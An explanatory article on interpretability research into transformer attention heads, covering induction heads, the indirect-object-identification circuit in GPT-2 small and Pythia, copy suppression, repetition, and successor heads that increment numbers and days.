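# Attention heads for repeated words and numerical order, and why models of different sizes develop them at similar points in training

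## Attention heads, circuits and the case of induction heads

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer contains dozens to thousands of heads, and each one moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current position. Each head's behaviour comes from training rather than design, and most heads have no obvious purpose when a researcher first inspects them. But some have recognisable functions, such as responding when a word appears a second time, or raising the probability of "4" after "3" or of "Tuesday" after "Monday". The best known type, the induction head, continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text.

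Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that several of these heads appear after similar amounts of training text in models of very different sizes. The evidence for this shared timing comes mostly from one family of models, and researchers have proposed several explanations for it. Judging the evidence or the explanations requires some knowledge of what a head computes and how researchers determine when it first appears.

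### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Most readers would complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in. At the final "to", the vector starts with information about the word "to" alone and ends with information about the two names as well. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and keeps what one layer writes until another layer removes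 it.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information between positions. Without them, the prediction after "to" could depend on nothing except the word "to", and the model could learn only which tokens tend to follow which. A head works in two stages. It first computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. To do this it derives a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight. A head "attends to" a token when it puts a large weight on that token's position. In the second stage the head reads information from each position in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In symbols, the output at position i is

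output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) · xⱼ · W_V · W_O

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, a(i, j) is the attention weight, and W_V and W_O are matrices that the model learns in training. The weights a(i, j) come from two other matrices, one for queries and one for keys. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as two separable parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (for output and value) determines what it writes once it attends there. In the example, a head at the final "to" might attend to "Mary" through its QK circuit and raise the probability of "Mary" through its OV circuit.

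Each layer of the transformer also contains an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had much less success in understanding them than in understanding heads. Some tasks with numbers depend on both heads and MLP layers, such as completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

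After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a logit, or raw score, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since every component only adds to the residual stream, the logits are a sum of contributions. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum as one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token. A researcher can calculate how much a single head raised the logit for "Mary" relative to the logit for "John". This calculation captures only the head's direct effect, but a head can also act indirectly by changing what later layers read.

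### How a head gets its job title

Researchers usually begin with a head's attention pattern, meaning the weights it produces on texts they have chosen. These patterns can mislead, because a head may give a token a large weight while moving little information from it. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads attend to the first token of the text when there is nothing to match, and that heads in general tend to move very little information from such default positions.

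The OV circuit gives a second kind of evidence. In a copying head, attending to a token raises that token's logit. But copying is common. In one single-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree, so a head's label normally has to describe both what it writes and where it attends.

Neither observation shows that the model depends on the head. To test that, researchers use ablation. They remove the head's output, often by setting it to zero, and measure how the model's performance changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy on artificial token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of other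 heads, chosen at random, reduced accuracy little or not at all. Without that comparison, the drop in accuracy from removing induction heads could have reflected general damage to the model.

Patching is a gentler intervention in which the researcher copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. Most tasks involve several components together. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that suffices to reproduce a model's behaviour on one task, and patching is the basis for testing circuits. Tigges and colleagues study circuits made up of heads, MLP layers and the connections between them.

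To test a circuit, Tigges and colleagues prepare a corrupted version of the sentence about John and Mary, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose correct completion is "John". They then run the model on the original sentence, but replace the values on every connection outside the proposed circuit with those from the corrupted run. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. In practice, they search for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance, and such circuits often contain less than 5% of the model's connections. A faithful circuit can still omit components that the model uses, and they note that no definitive method exists for ruling this out.

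### The induction head, step by step

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in small models without MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later gave a definition that applies to models of any size. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). For example, after "A B ... A", the head raises the probability of B.

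Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and later the word "Mrs" appears again. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token, so A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley".

1. At the position of "Dursley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back. It writes into the residual stream at "Dursley" a record that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head forms a query from the current token, "Mrs".
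3. The induction head's keys come from the records that the previous-token head wrote. The key at "Dursley" contains "Mrs", so it matches the query and "Dursley" receives most of the attention.
4. The OV circuit copies the token at that position, and the logit of "Dursley" rises.

The mechanism needs two layers because of the third step. The attention weight on "Dursley" has to depend on the token before it, but a head in the first layer can compare only the current token and the attended token. A head in an earlier layer must first copy information about the preceding token to the position of "Dursley". In line with this, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models.

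Later interventions support this account. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that removing both previous-token heads from a model with 127 million parameters lowered an induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The researchers also wrote the circuit into a model by hand, setting each head's query to read the current token and its key to read the previous one. These heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training. In a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described testing how complete the account is by replacing the heads' attention weights in two-layer models with idealised versions. Perfect attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of what the previous-token head contributed. For the induction head, the simple "A B ... A" rule recovered about 65%, and a version that also matched on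 two preceding tokens added another 10%.

Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second route to the same behaviour in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this route, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, which the induction head then shifts forward by one. This requires position information in the residual stream. The Pythia models supply most of the timing evidence, and their rotary embeddings do not put position information there, so the previous-token route is the relevant one for them.

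### The prefix-matching score

To date the appearance of induction heads, researchers need a number they can compute for every head at every stage of training. The usual choice is the prefix-matching score. The researcher generates a sequence of n random tokens, repeats it once, and feeds both copies to the model. For each token in the second copy, the score takes the attention that the head puts on the token just after the previous occurrence, and then averages:

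score = (1/n) · Σ a(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses n = 50. At position 51, which repeats the first token, the formula takes the attention on position 2. A head that always attended to the right place would score 1, and one that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. The tokens need to be random because, on ordinary language, a cruder head would also score well, such as one that attends to any earlier word that would plausibly come next. Olsson and colleagues used a variant with 25 random tokens in four copies.

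The prefix-matching score measures attention, not copying, so a head can score high without copying much. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying (on a scale from −1 to 1). That head helped with translation, where the right output is a different word with the same meaning. The score also varies continuously, so anyone who reports when induction heads "appeared" has to choose a threshold or fit a curve.

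### An abrupt appearance early in training

Training proceeds in updates, which many papers call steps. In each update the model processes a batch of text segments, and the training procedure then changes the weights slightly so that this text becomes more probable. The batch size is the number of segments, and the context length is the number of tokens in each. The amount of text that the model has processed so far is its token count:

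token count = updates × batch size × context length

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher can later score the heads in each checkpoint to see when they change.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic did this for 34 models. Their full-scale series ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training. Olsson and colleagues put this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is the first 1 to 2% of training for large models. In a separate series of small models with up to six layers, the heads formed after about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

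The models' predictions changed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss, a measure of prediction error, at the 50th and the 500th token of a text. A model that makes good use of earlier text should have a lower loss at the 500th. The difference in loss was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) before the window and about 0.4 nats after it, and stayed near that value for the rest of training in models of all sizes. They call this improvement in-context learning and proposed that induction heads produce most of it.

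The causal evidence is good for small models, where ablating induction heads removed much of the gain. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each key could mix with the preceding token's key, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning for the first time and two-layer models developed it earlier. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the ability arose because the head formed. Researchers also disagree about what induction heads do in larger models. Aoyama and colleagues point out that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute learning from a few examples in the prompt to a different set, the "function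 vector heads".

Olsson and colleagues raise the alternative possibility that the window is when a model first learns to pass information from one layer's heads to another's, and that induction heads are one of several results. If so, any other head that relies on heads in earlier layers could appear at about the same time.

The timing of the change is known only roughly. Each full-scale model had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, at intervals that doubled. One was at 2.15 billion tokens, and for the smaller models in the series the next was at about 4.3 billion. Two models whose heads formed at opposite ends of that gap would look the same, so the timing could differ by nearly a factor of two without showing in these data. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The small models did show the same change on a second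 dataset made up only of books. They also shared a training schedule in which the learning rate, which controls how large each update is, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The rate was still rising when the change began in these models, although Olsson and colleagues did not think the schedule explained the change.

Later work has found induction heads forming well outside these windows. Aoyama and colleagues cite a range of 64 million to 2 billion tokens from earlier experiments and link the timing to batch size and context length.

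### Pythia and its checkpoints

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) noted in *Pythia* that most studies of how models change during training had relied on models or checkpoints that outsiders could not obtain. In response, they built Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest has 48 attention heads and the largest has 1,440. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates.

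Every Pythia model is trained on batches of 1,024 segments of 2,048 tokens, so each update processes 2,097,152 tokens. Training lasts 143,000 updates, or about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 updates.

| Checkpoint (updates) | Token count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 134 million |
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
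| 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion |

Pythia's checkpoints are dense at the very start of training but sparse in the period that matters most for studying induction heads, with only one between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues still considered Pythia the only available model family with early enough checkpoints for studying how these heads form. In OLMo, another open family, the first checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.

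The models within each Pythia set read the same text in the same order, which makes comparisons between sizes cleaner. But every update also uses the same number of tokens, so two models that develop a head after the same number of tokens have also had the same number of updates, and comparing them cannot show which of the two matters. The learning rate does vary with size, and its listed value for the smallest model is about eight times that for the largest. Biderman and colleagues released only one training run per model and dataset, having estimated that 25 runs of each with different random seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. The original release therefore cannot be used to measure how much the timing would vary by chance between two runs of the same size.

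## Heads that respond to repeated words

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", because "John" has appeared twice and "Mary" only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified which heads perform it in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56.

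Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, replaces what one head sends to a later component with the value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls, the model relies on that connection. They found a circuit of 26 heads.

### How GPT-2 small gets from "John" to "Mary"

A label such as 9.6 gives the layer and then the head, counting both from zero. The main steps are:

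1. At "and", the token after the first "John", previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the preceding token was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "John". Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) attend to "and", using the record from step 1. Both types write information about where the first "John" is.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring that information to the current position.
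4. Also at "to", name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) form their queries. Because of what the S-inhibition heads wrote, these queries match "Mary" better than either "John". On average the name-mover heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary".
5. The OV circuits of the name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, and its logit rises.

To check the last step, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name-mover head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

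On their own, the induction heads would raise the probability of "and", the word that followed "John" earlier. Unusually, later heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how this works.

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on either the name or its position. To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. In one test they swapped the names in the first clause ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), which keeps the repeated name but changes its position. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". When they put random names in the original positions instead, it fell only to 2.45. A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried, with an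 average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Here "position" is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. "Name" is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 if the two names are swapped. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. It also seems to encode relative position (how far back the first "John" is), since adding text before the sentence left the logit difference unchanged.

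### How complete the circuit is

With the model's other heads switched off, the circuit produces a logit difference of about 3.1, which is 87% of the full model's. Wang and colleagues switched heads off by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over other sentences. They found this less noisy than setting the output to zero, since later components may depend on a head's usual output.

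Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both detect the repetition, and both affect the circuit's output. Removing the duplicate-token heads from the circuit, including a less precise one (head 0.10), lowered the logit difference to 0.60. Removing the induction heads lowered it to 0.97, and removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it to 0.24.

The name-mover heads are much easier to replace. Removing all three from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, which Wang and colleagues call backup name-mover heads, began to copy "Mary" in their place. A head may therefore contribute a lot in the full model even if removing it causes only a small drop.

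If the circuit relies on the repetition of "John", then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues tested passages in which an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", came between the two mentions of "John". The model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

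Still, the model was right in about three quarters of the confusing cases, and the circuit does not fully explain why. The previous-token heads may be part of the reason. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that, when both names appear twice, these heads still attend more strongly to the first "John" than to the first "Mary".

The circuit must also leave out something the model uses, because Wang and colleagues found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. They studied only heads, yet the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first. They inferred from the effect on later heads that duplicate-token heads copy positions, but did not confirm this in the weights.

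### Measuring attention to an earlier copy

The test for duplicate-token heads reuses the input of the prefix-matching test, n random tokens repeated once. For each token in the second copy, the duplicate-token score takes the attention on the identical token one sequence length back:

duplicate-token score = (1/n) · Σ a(i, i − n), for i from n + 1 to 2n

The prefix-matching score, also called the induction score, measures attention one position later, at a(i, i − n + 1). Wang and colleagues used n = 100. At position 101, the duplicate-token score measures attention to position 1, which holds the same token, and the induction score measures attention to position 2, which holds the token that came next. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so no head can score close to 1 on both.

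Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three highest scorers in GPT-2 small, which confirms that they respond to repetition outside the IOI task. Head 0.10 did not have an unusually high score. In ordinary text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name it attends to the earlier mention. A test on random tokens will miss a head that responds only to certain kinds of repeated word, such as names.

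GPT-2 small has three heads in its first layer that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Head 0.1 attends mainly to nearby copies, and its attention falls exponentially with distance. Head 0.5 spreads its attention almost evenly over all copies, although it seems to group some common tokens together, such as commas, full stops and "and". Head 0.10 also attends to nearby copies, but puts only about a quarter of its attention on them.

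What these heads can pass on depends on how GPT-2 represents position. Before the first layer, the model adds a position vector to each token's vector. A first-layer head that attends to copies of token t at positions i₁, i₂ and so on therefore reads approximately

c · (E(t) + Σⱼ wⱼ · P(iⱼ))

where E(t) is the vector for the token, P(iⱼ) is the vector for the position of one copy, wⱼ is the attention on that copy and c is a scaling factor. The E(t) term is the same whether or not the token is a repeat. The position term shifts when some of the attention goes to an earlier copy, and later components can detect that shift. One neuron in the first MLP layer appears to do so. Its activation rises by about 1 when the copies are on average 100 tokens back, and it tends to respond to key terms that recur about once a paragraph rather than to very common words.

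Models with rotary embeddings, such as Pythia and Llama 2, have no such position vectors. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, as a result, the first attention layer produces the same output for a single token as for a long run of that token. A head's output is a weighted average, and the average of identical values is that same value. For the same reason, a first-layer head in Pythia cannot pass on the position of an earlier copy the way GPT-2's heads do.

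A duplicate-token head only signals that a word has been repeated, and later heads determine how the model uses that signal. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that head 0.1 was also important for continuing a series, where it seemed to respond to repeats in general rather than to members of the series. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied a task in which the model reads a list of several coloured objects and must then give the colour of one of them. The second mention of the object activates many of the same duplicate-token and induction heads as the second "John". Their signal helps the model identify the word to copy in the colour task and the word to ignore in the IOI task.

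### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to "Mary" just as the name-mover heads do but lower its logit. Removing both from the circuit raised the logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07. It was unclear why a trained model would contain heads that lower the logit of the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found an explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text.

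McDougall and colleagues give the example of the phrase "All's fair in love and war". After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression. In the IOI sentence, the same behaviour makes the prediction worse, because earlier layers predict "Mary", which has already appeared but is the correct next word.

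To find out how often the head acts this way, they set three conditions for a token in the text:

- Before head 10.7 acts, the token is one of the model's ten most likely predictions.
- The token is one of the two that the head attends to most.
- The token is one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

To check the first condition, McDougall and colleagues obtained a prediction from partway through the model with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into probabilities as if it were the final layer's output. They then sampled from the 5% of cases in which removing the head worsened the model's predictions most. In that sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions.

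The head's weights show the same pattern. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, a query that represents a prediction of a token matches that token better than any other.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. In the example, this retains the suppression of "love" and discards the rest. They call this copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) and score it as

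share explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

Both terms are the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after an ablation, averaged over a large sample of text. The KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. D_CSPA is the divergence when the head can only suppress copies. D_MA is the divergence under mean ablation, which removes the head's direct effect on the output. A score of 1 would mean that copy suppression accounts for the head's entire effect, and a score of 0 would mean that keeping only copy suppression is no better than removing the head.

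Head 10.7 scored 76.9%. Restricting only where the head reads from gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part comes from what it writes. McDougall and colleagues also say they cannot predict exactly when the head will suppress a word, or how strongly.

The behaviour extends beyond names. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would raise, more than any other head in the model does. Earlier researchers had proposed that when a prompt contains a false statement, certain heads help the model recall the truth by suppressing the falsehood. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines such prompts and proposes instead that these heads suppress copying in general, and would also suppress a true statement in the prompt.

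Copy suppression also partly explains why GPT-2 small still performs so well without its name-mover heads. When those heads no longer predict "Mary", the suppressing heads have less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's compensation to this, and most of the rest to backup heads.

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why such heads form, but call them speculative. The heads may correct earlier heads that copy too readily. They may keep the model from being overconfident, and head 10.7 does reduce GPT-2 small's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it. Or they may offset a side effect of GPT-2's design, which uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. This last explanation cannot fully explain why the heads form, because McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy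 suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

At least in very small models, training can produce suppression as one half of a solution rather than as a correction of earlier mistakes. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a copy-suppressing head that worked in parallel with the copying head. It had no access to the copying head's output, so it could not have been responding to that head's errors. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained one-layer models on a symbolic version of the IOI task. A model with one head could not solve the task, but a model with two heads and the same number of parameters solved it perfectly. One of its heads added support for candidates, and the other suppressed the wrong one.

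### The same task in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues looked for the IOI circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model does not learn the task. The circuit has the same overall structure as in GPT-2 small. Induction and duplicate-token heads supply information to S-inhibition heads, which direct the name-mover heads towards "Mary". Together, name-mover and copy-suppression heads account for more than 70% of the direct effect that heads have on the logit difference.

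But in Pythia the copy-suppression heads improve performance on the task. Earlier components already predict both names strongly, and these heads lower the prediction for the name that has appeared more often, "John". In GPT-2 small they lower the prediction for "Mary", which harms performance. Whether copy suppression helps therefore depends on what the earlier layers predict.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, reached a similar result by another method. In each of three Pythia models, they replaced the output of one head at a time with an average and picked the head whose replacement most reduced the logit difference.

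| Pythia model | Head | Attention from the final "to" to the second "John" | Fall in logit difference when replaced | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 8.9 | 0.93 | 2.66 | 78% |
| 410M | 12.12 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 90% |
| 1B | 11.0 | 0.53 | 1.59 | 99% |

All three heads attend to the same token as an S-inhibition head would, but they also directly lower the logit of "John". Because Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that help, their result does not show that every suppressing head in Pythia helps. Accuracy remained well above the 50% expected by chance, so other components also contribute.

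Dahiya and Blondin also found that Pythia models go through a period early in training when they favour "John". At its worst point, the 160M model chose the right name only 32% of the time. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name, while head 8.9 put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". Replacing the output of the copying heads with an average improved the logit difference by 0.80. When they put the fully trained model's weights for head 8.9 into the early model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value.

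This order fits the idea that suppression develops in response to excessive copying. But Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might produce the same order for other reasons, and that telling these explanations apart would require changing the data or intervening during training.

Tigges and colleagues also found duplicate-token heads in the circuits of the larger Pythia models but none in that of Pythia-160M, which detects the repetition with induction heads alone. They classed a head as a duplicate-token head if it influenced the S-inhibition heads, had an above-average duplicate-token score and showed the right attention pattern on inspection. Because the score only had to be above average, an overly strict threshold probably does not explain the absence in Pythia-160M. They also found that Pythia's S-inhibition heads pass on positional information, as GPT-2's do. Pythia models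 have no position vectors, so they must derive that information in some other way.

### When a word has appeared more than once before

The standard tests give each token only one earlier copy, so they cannot show what a head does when there are several, as is common in real text. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times and found that induction heads in the same layer behaved differently. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A fourth also spread its attention over all the repetitions, but included the words around the expected one.

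The researchers then scrambled the third repetition of the phrase, so that it no longer helped to predict what came next. Two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they mixed three versions of the phrase, each with the same words in a different order. Most of the heads attended mainly to earlier copies of the matching version, though one began to do so only after the first few phrases. A rule based only on the current word cannot produce this behaviour, so the heads must also receive information about the words before it.

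Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found similar heads in ordinary prose. He recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on passages from four novels. Leaving aside default positions such as the first token, only 1.5% of attention went to an earlier copy of the current token, and 1.7% to the token after its last occurrence. But a few heads specialise in repeated tokens. Head 15.21, for example, put 29% of its attention on earlier copies. It gave a copy 16 times as much attention as it gave the average token at that distance, and 100 times as much if the token before the copy also matched the token before the current one.

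Oskin also compared 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences with a simple rule that picks the occurrence whose preceding words best match the current ones. The heads and the rule agreed about half the time. When they differed and the heads predicted correctly, the occurrence the heads attended to usually had no preceding word in common with the current text, and it was the most recent one less than half the time. It often came from the same scene. For instance, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach", from an earlier "to tell the coach". Oskin ablated no heads, so these results do not show that the model depends on them.

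Context also matters in a more controlled setting. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences that list alternatives and repeat one of them. Induction heads in Llama 2 attended strongly to the item due to be repeated, and showed no such attention in control sentences.

Models can also get stuck repeating themselves, and different heads contribute depending on how the loop begins. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had Pythia models continue ordinary sentences, always taking the most likely next token, and the text ended in a loop in 82% of cases. They then prompted the model with two copies of the looping phrase, which produced the same output. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, heads 4.4 and 9.9 supported the loop in both settings. Head 8.12 supported it only when it arose from ordinary text, and head 10.2 only after the repeated prompt. The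 repeated prompt also activated several heads that made the loop less likely to continue, and their number and strength grew with each repetition. With ordinary text, no head significantly reduced the likelihood of the loop continuing.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that individual neurons also help cause repetition, and notes that researchers had not yet studied how these neurons interact with induction heads.

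The number of copying heads also depends on whether the model has another component for copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a dedicated component that copies from earlier text. On repeated random sequences of length 128, these models had only 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3 but copied more accurately than ordinary models of the same size, which had 13 to 15 such heads. Ordinary transformers may therefore develop so many induction heads partly because they have no other component for copying.

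## Heads that increment numbers, and how models compare them

A copying head can only raise the probability of a word that is already in the text. It can't help predict the label after items 1, 2 and 3 in a numbered list, because 4 has not appeared yet. Some attention heads attend to an item in an ordered series and raise the probability of the next item. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) named these successor heads in *Successor Heads*.

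Comparing two numbers is a different task from incrementing one. The sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" has 67 acceptable two-digit endings, from 33 to 99, and 33 unacceptable ones. Incrementing 32 gives only 33, which isn't enough to determine that 58 is possible and 19 is not. In the models that researchers have examined most closely, attention heads bring the numbers together and MLP layers do nearly all of the comparing.

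### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

Gould and colleagues look for successor heads in a model's weights. For each head, they calculate what it would add to the logits if it put all its attention on a single token t:

logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E(t))

The formula runs from right to left. With "Monday" as the token:

1. The embedding matrix W_E turns "Monday" into a vector.
2. The model's first MLP layer, MLP₀, transforms that vector.
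3. W_OV, which combines the head's W_V and W_O matrices, gives the vector that the head would write.
4. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the result into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

If "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than the other six days, the head has incremented "Monday" correctly.

This path skips all the other layers. To test whether the head is needed, Gould and colleagues checked what GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B would predict from the output of the first MLP layer alone. The prediction was the next item in the series less than 1% of the time. More often, it was a word that commonly follows, such as "time" after "first" or "morning" after "Sunday".

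They ran the test on eight series:

| Series | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Numerals | 1 to 200 |
| Number words | one to twenty |
| Ordinal words | first to tenth |
| Days | Monday to Sunday |
| Abbreviated days | Mon to Sun |
| Months | January to December |
| Abbreviated months | Jan to Dec |
| Letters | A to Z |

Days and months wrap around, so "Sunday" should give "Monday". The other series simply end. A head's successor score is the share of tokens that it increments correctly:

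successor score = tokens incremented correctly / tokens tested

A head counts as a successor head if its score is above one half. Numerals make up about two thirds of the list (before counting variants such as tokens with a leading space), so a head could in principle qualify by incrementing numerals alone.

The successor score measures what a head would write if it attended to a day or number, but not whether it ever does so in real text. The prefix-matching score for induction heads, by contrast, measures attention.

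Successor heads have been found in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They are rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next best head. Not every model has one, since no head in GPT-2 Large passed the threshold. Gould and colleagues also tracked the score during training, which later let researchers determine when the heads appeared.

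### A shared code for position in a series

One head can handle both months and numerals because the model represents their positions in a similar way. Gould and colleagues proposed that the output of the first MLP layer for a token such as "February" is approximately a sum of two parts:

vector for "February" ≈ (second in its series) + (a month)

To test this, they trained a pair of linear maps to separate a token's position from its series, then combined the position of one token with the series of another. The position of "February" and the series of "Monday" should give "Tuesday". On pairs held out of training, the combined vector always decoded to the right token.

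The maps also worked on most Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. The main exceptions were I, V and X, which came out as 9, 22 and 24, their positions in the alphabet, so the model had treated them as letters. In informal tests, the position part of "triangle" gave 3 and that of "week" gave 7.

The separation was less clean when the successor head had to use the combined vectors. It produced the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numerals. The maps had probably picked up something besides position that affected the head's output but not the decoding test.

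### Features that repeat every ten numbers

The part that encodes position has more structure. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses a model's internal vector as a sum of a few recurring directions, called features. For each numeral, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number.

Numerals that end in the same digit tended to share a feature. Within each group of ten, such as 3, 13, 23, ..., 93, an average of 58.5% of the numerals shared the group's most common feature. This gave ten "mod-10" features, f₀ to f₉, where f₂ is present in "2", "32" and "172" but also in "second", "twelve" and "February". When the successor head was given only one of these features, it raised the scores of numbers ending in the next digit.

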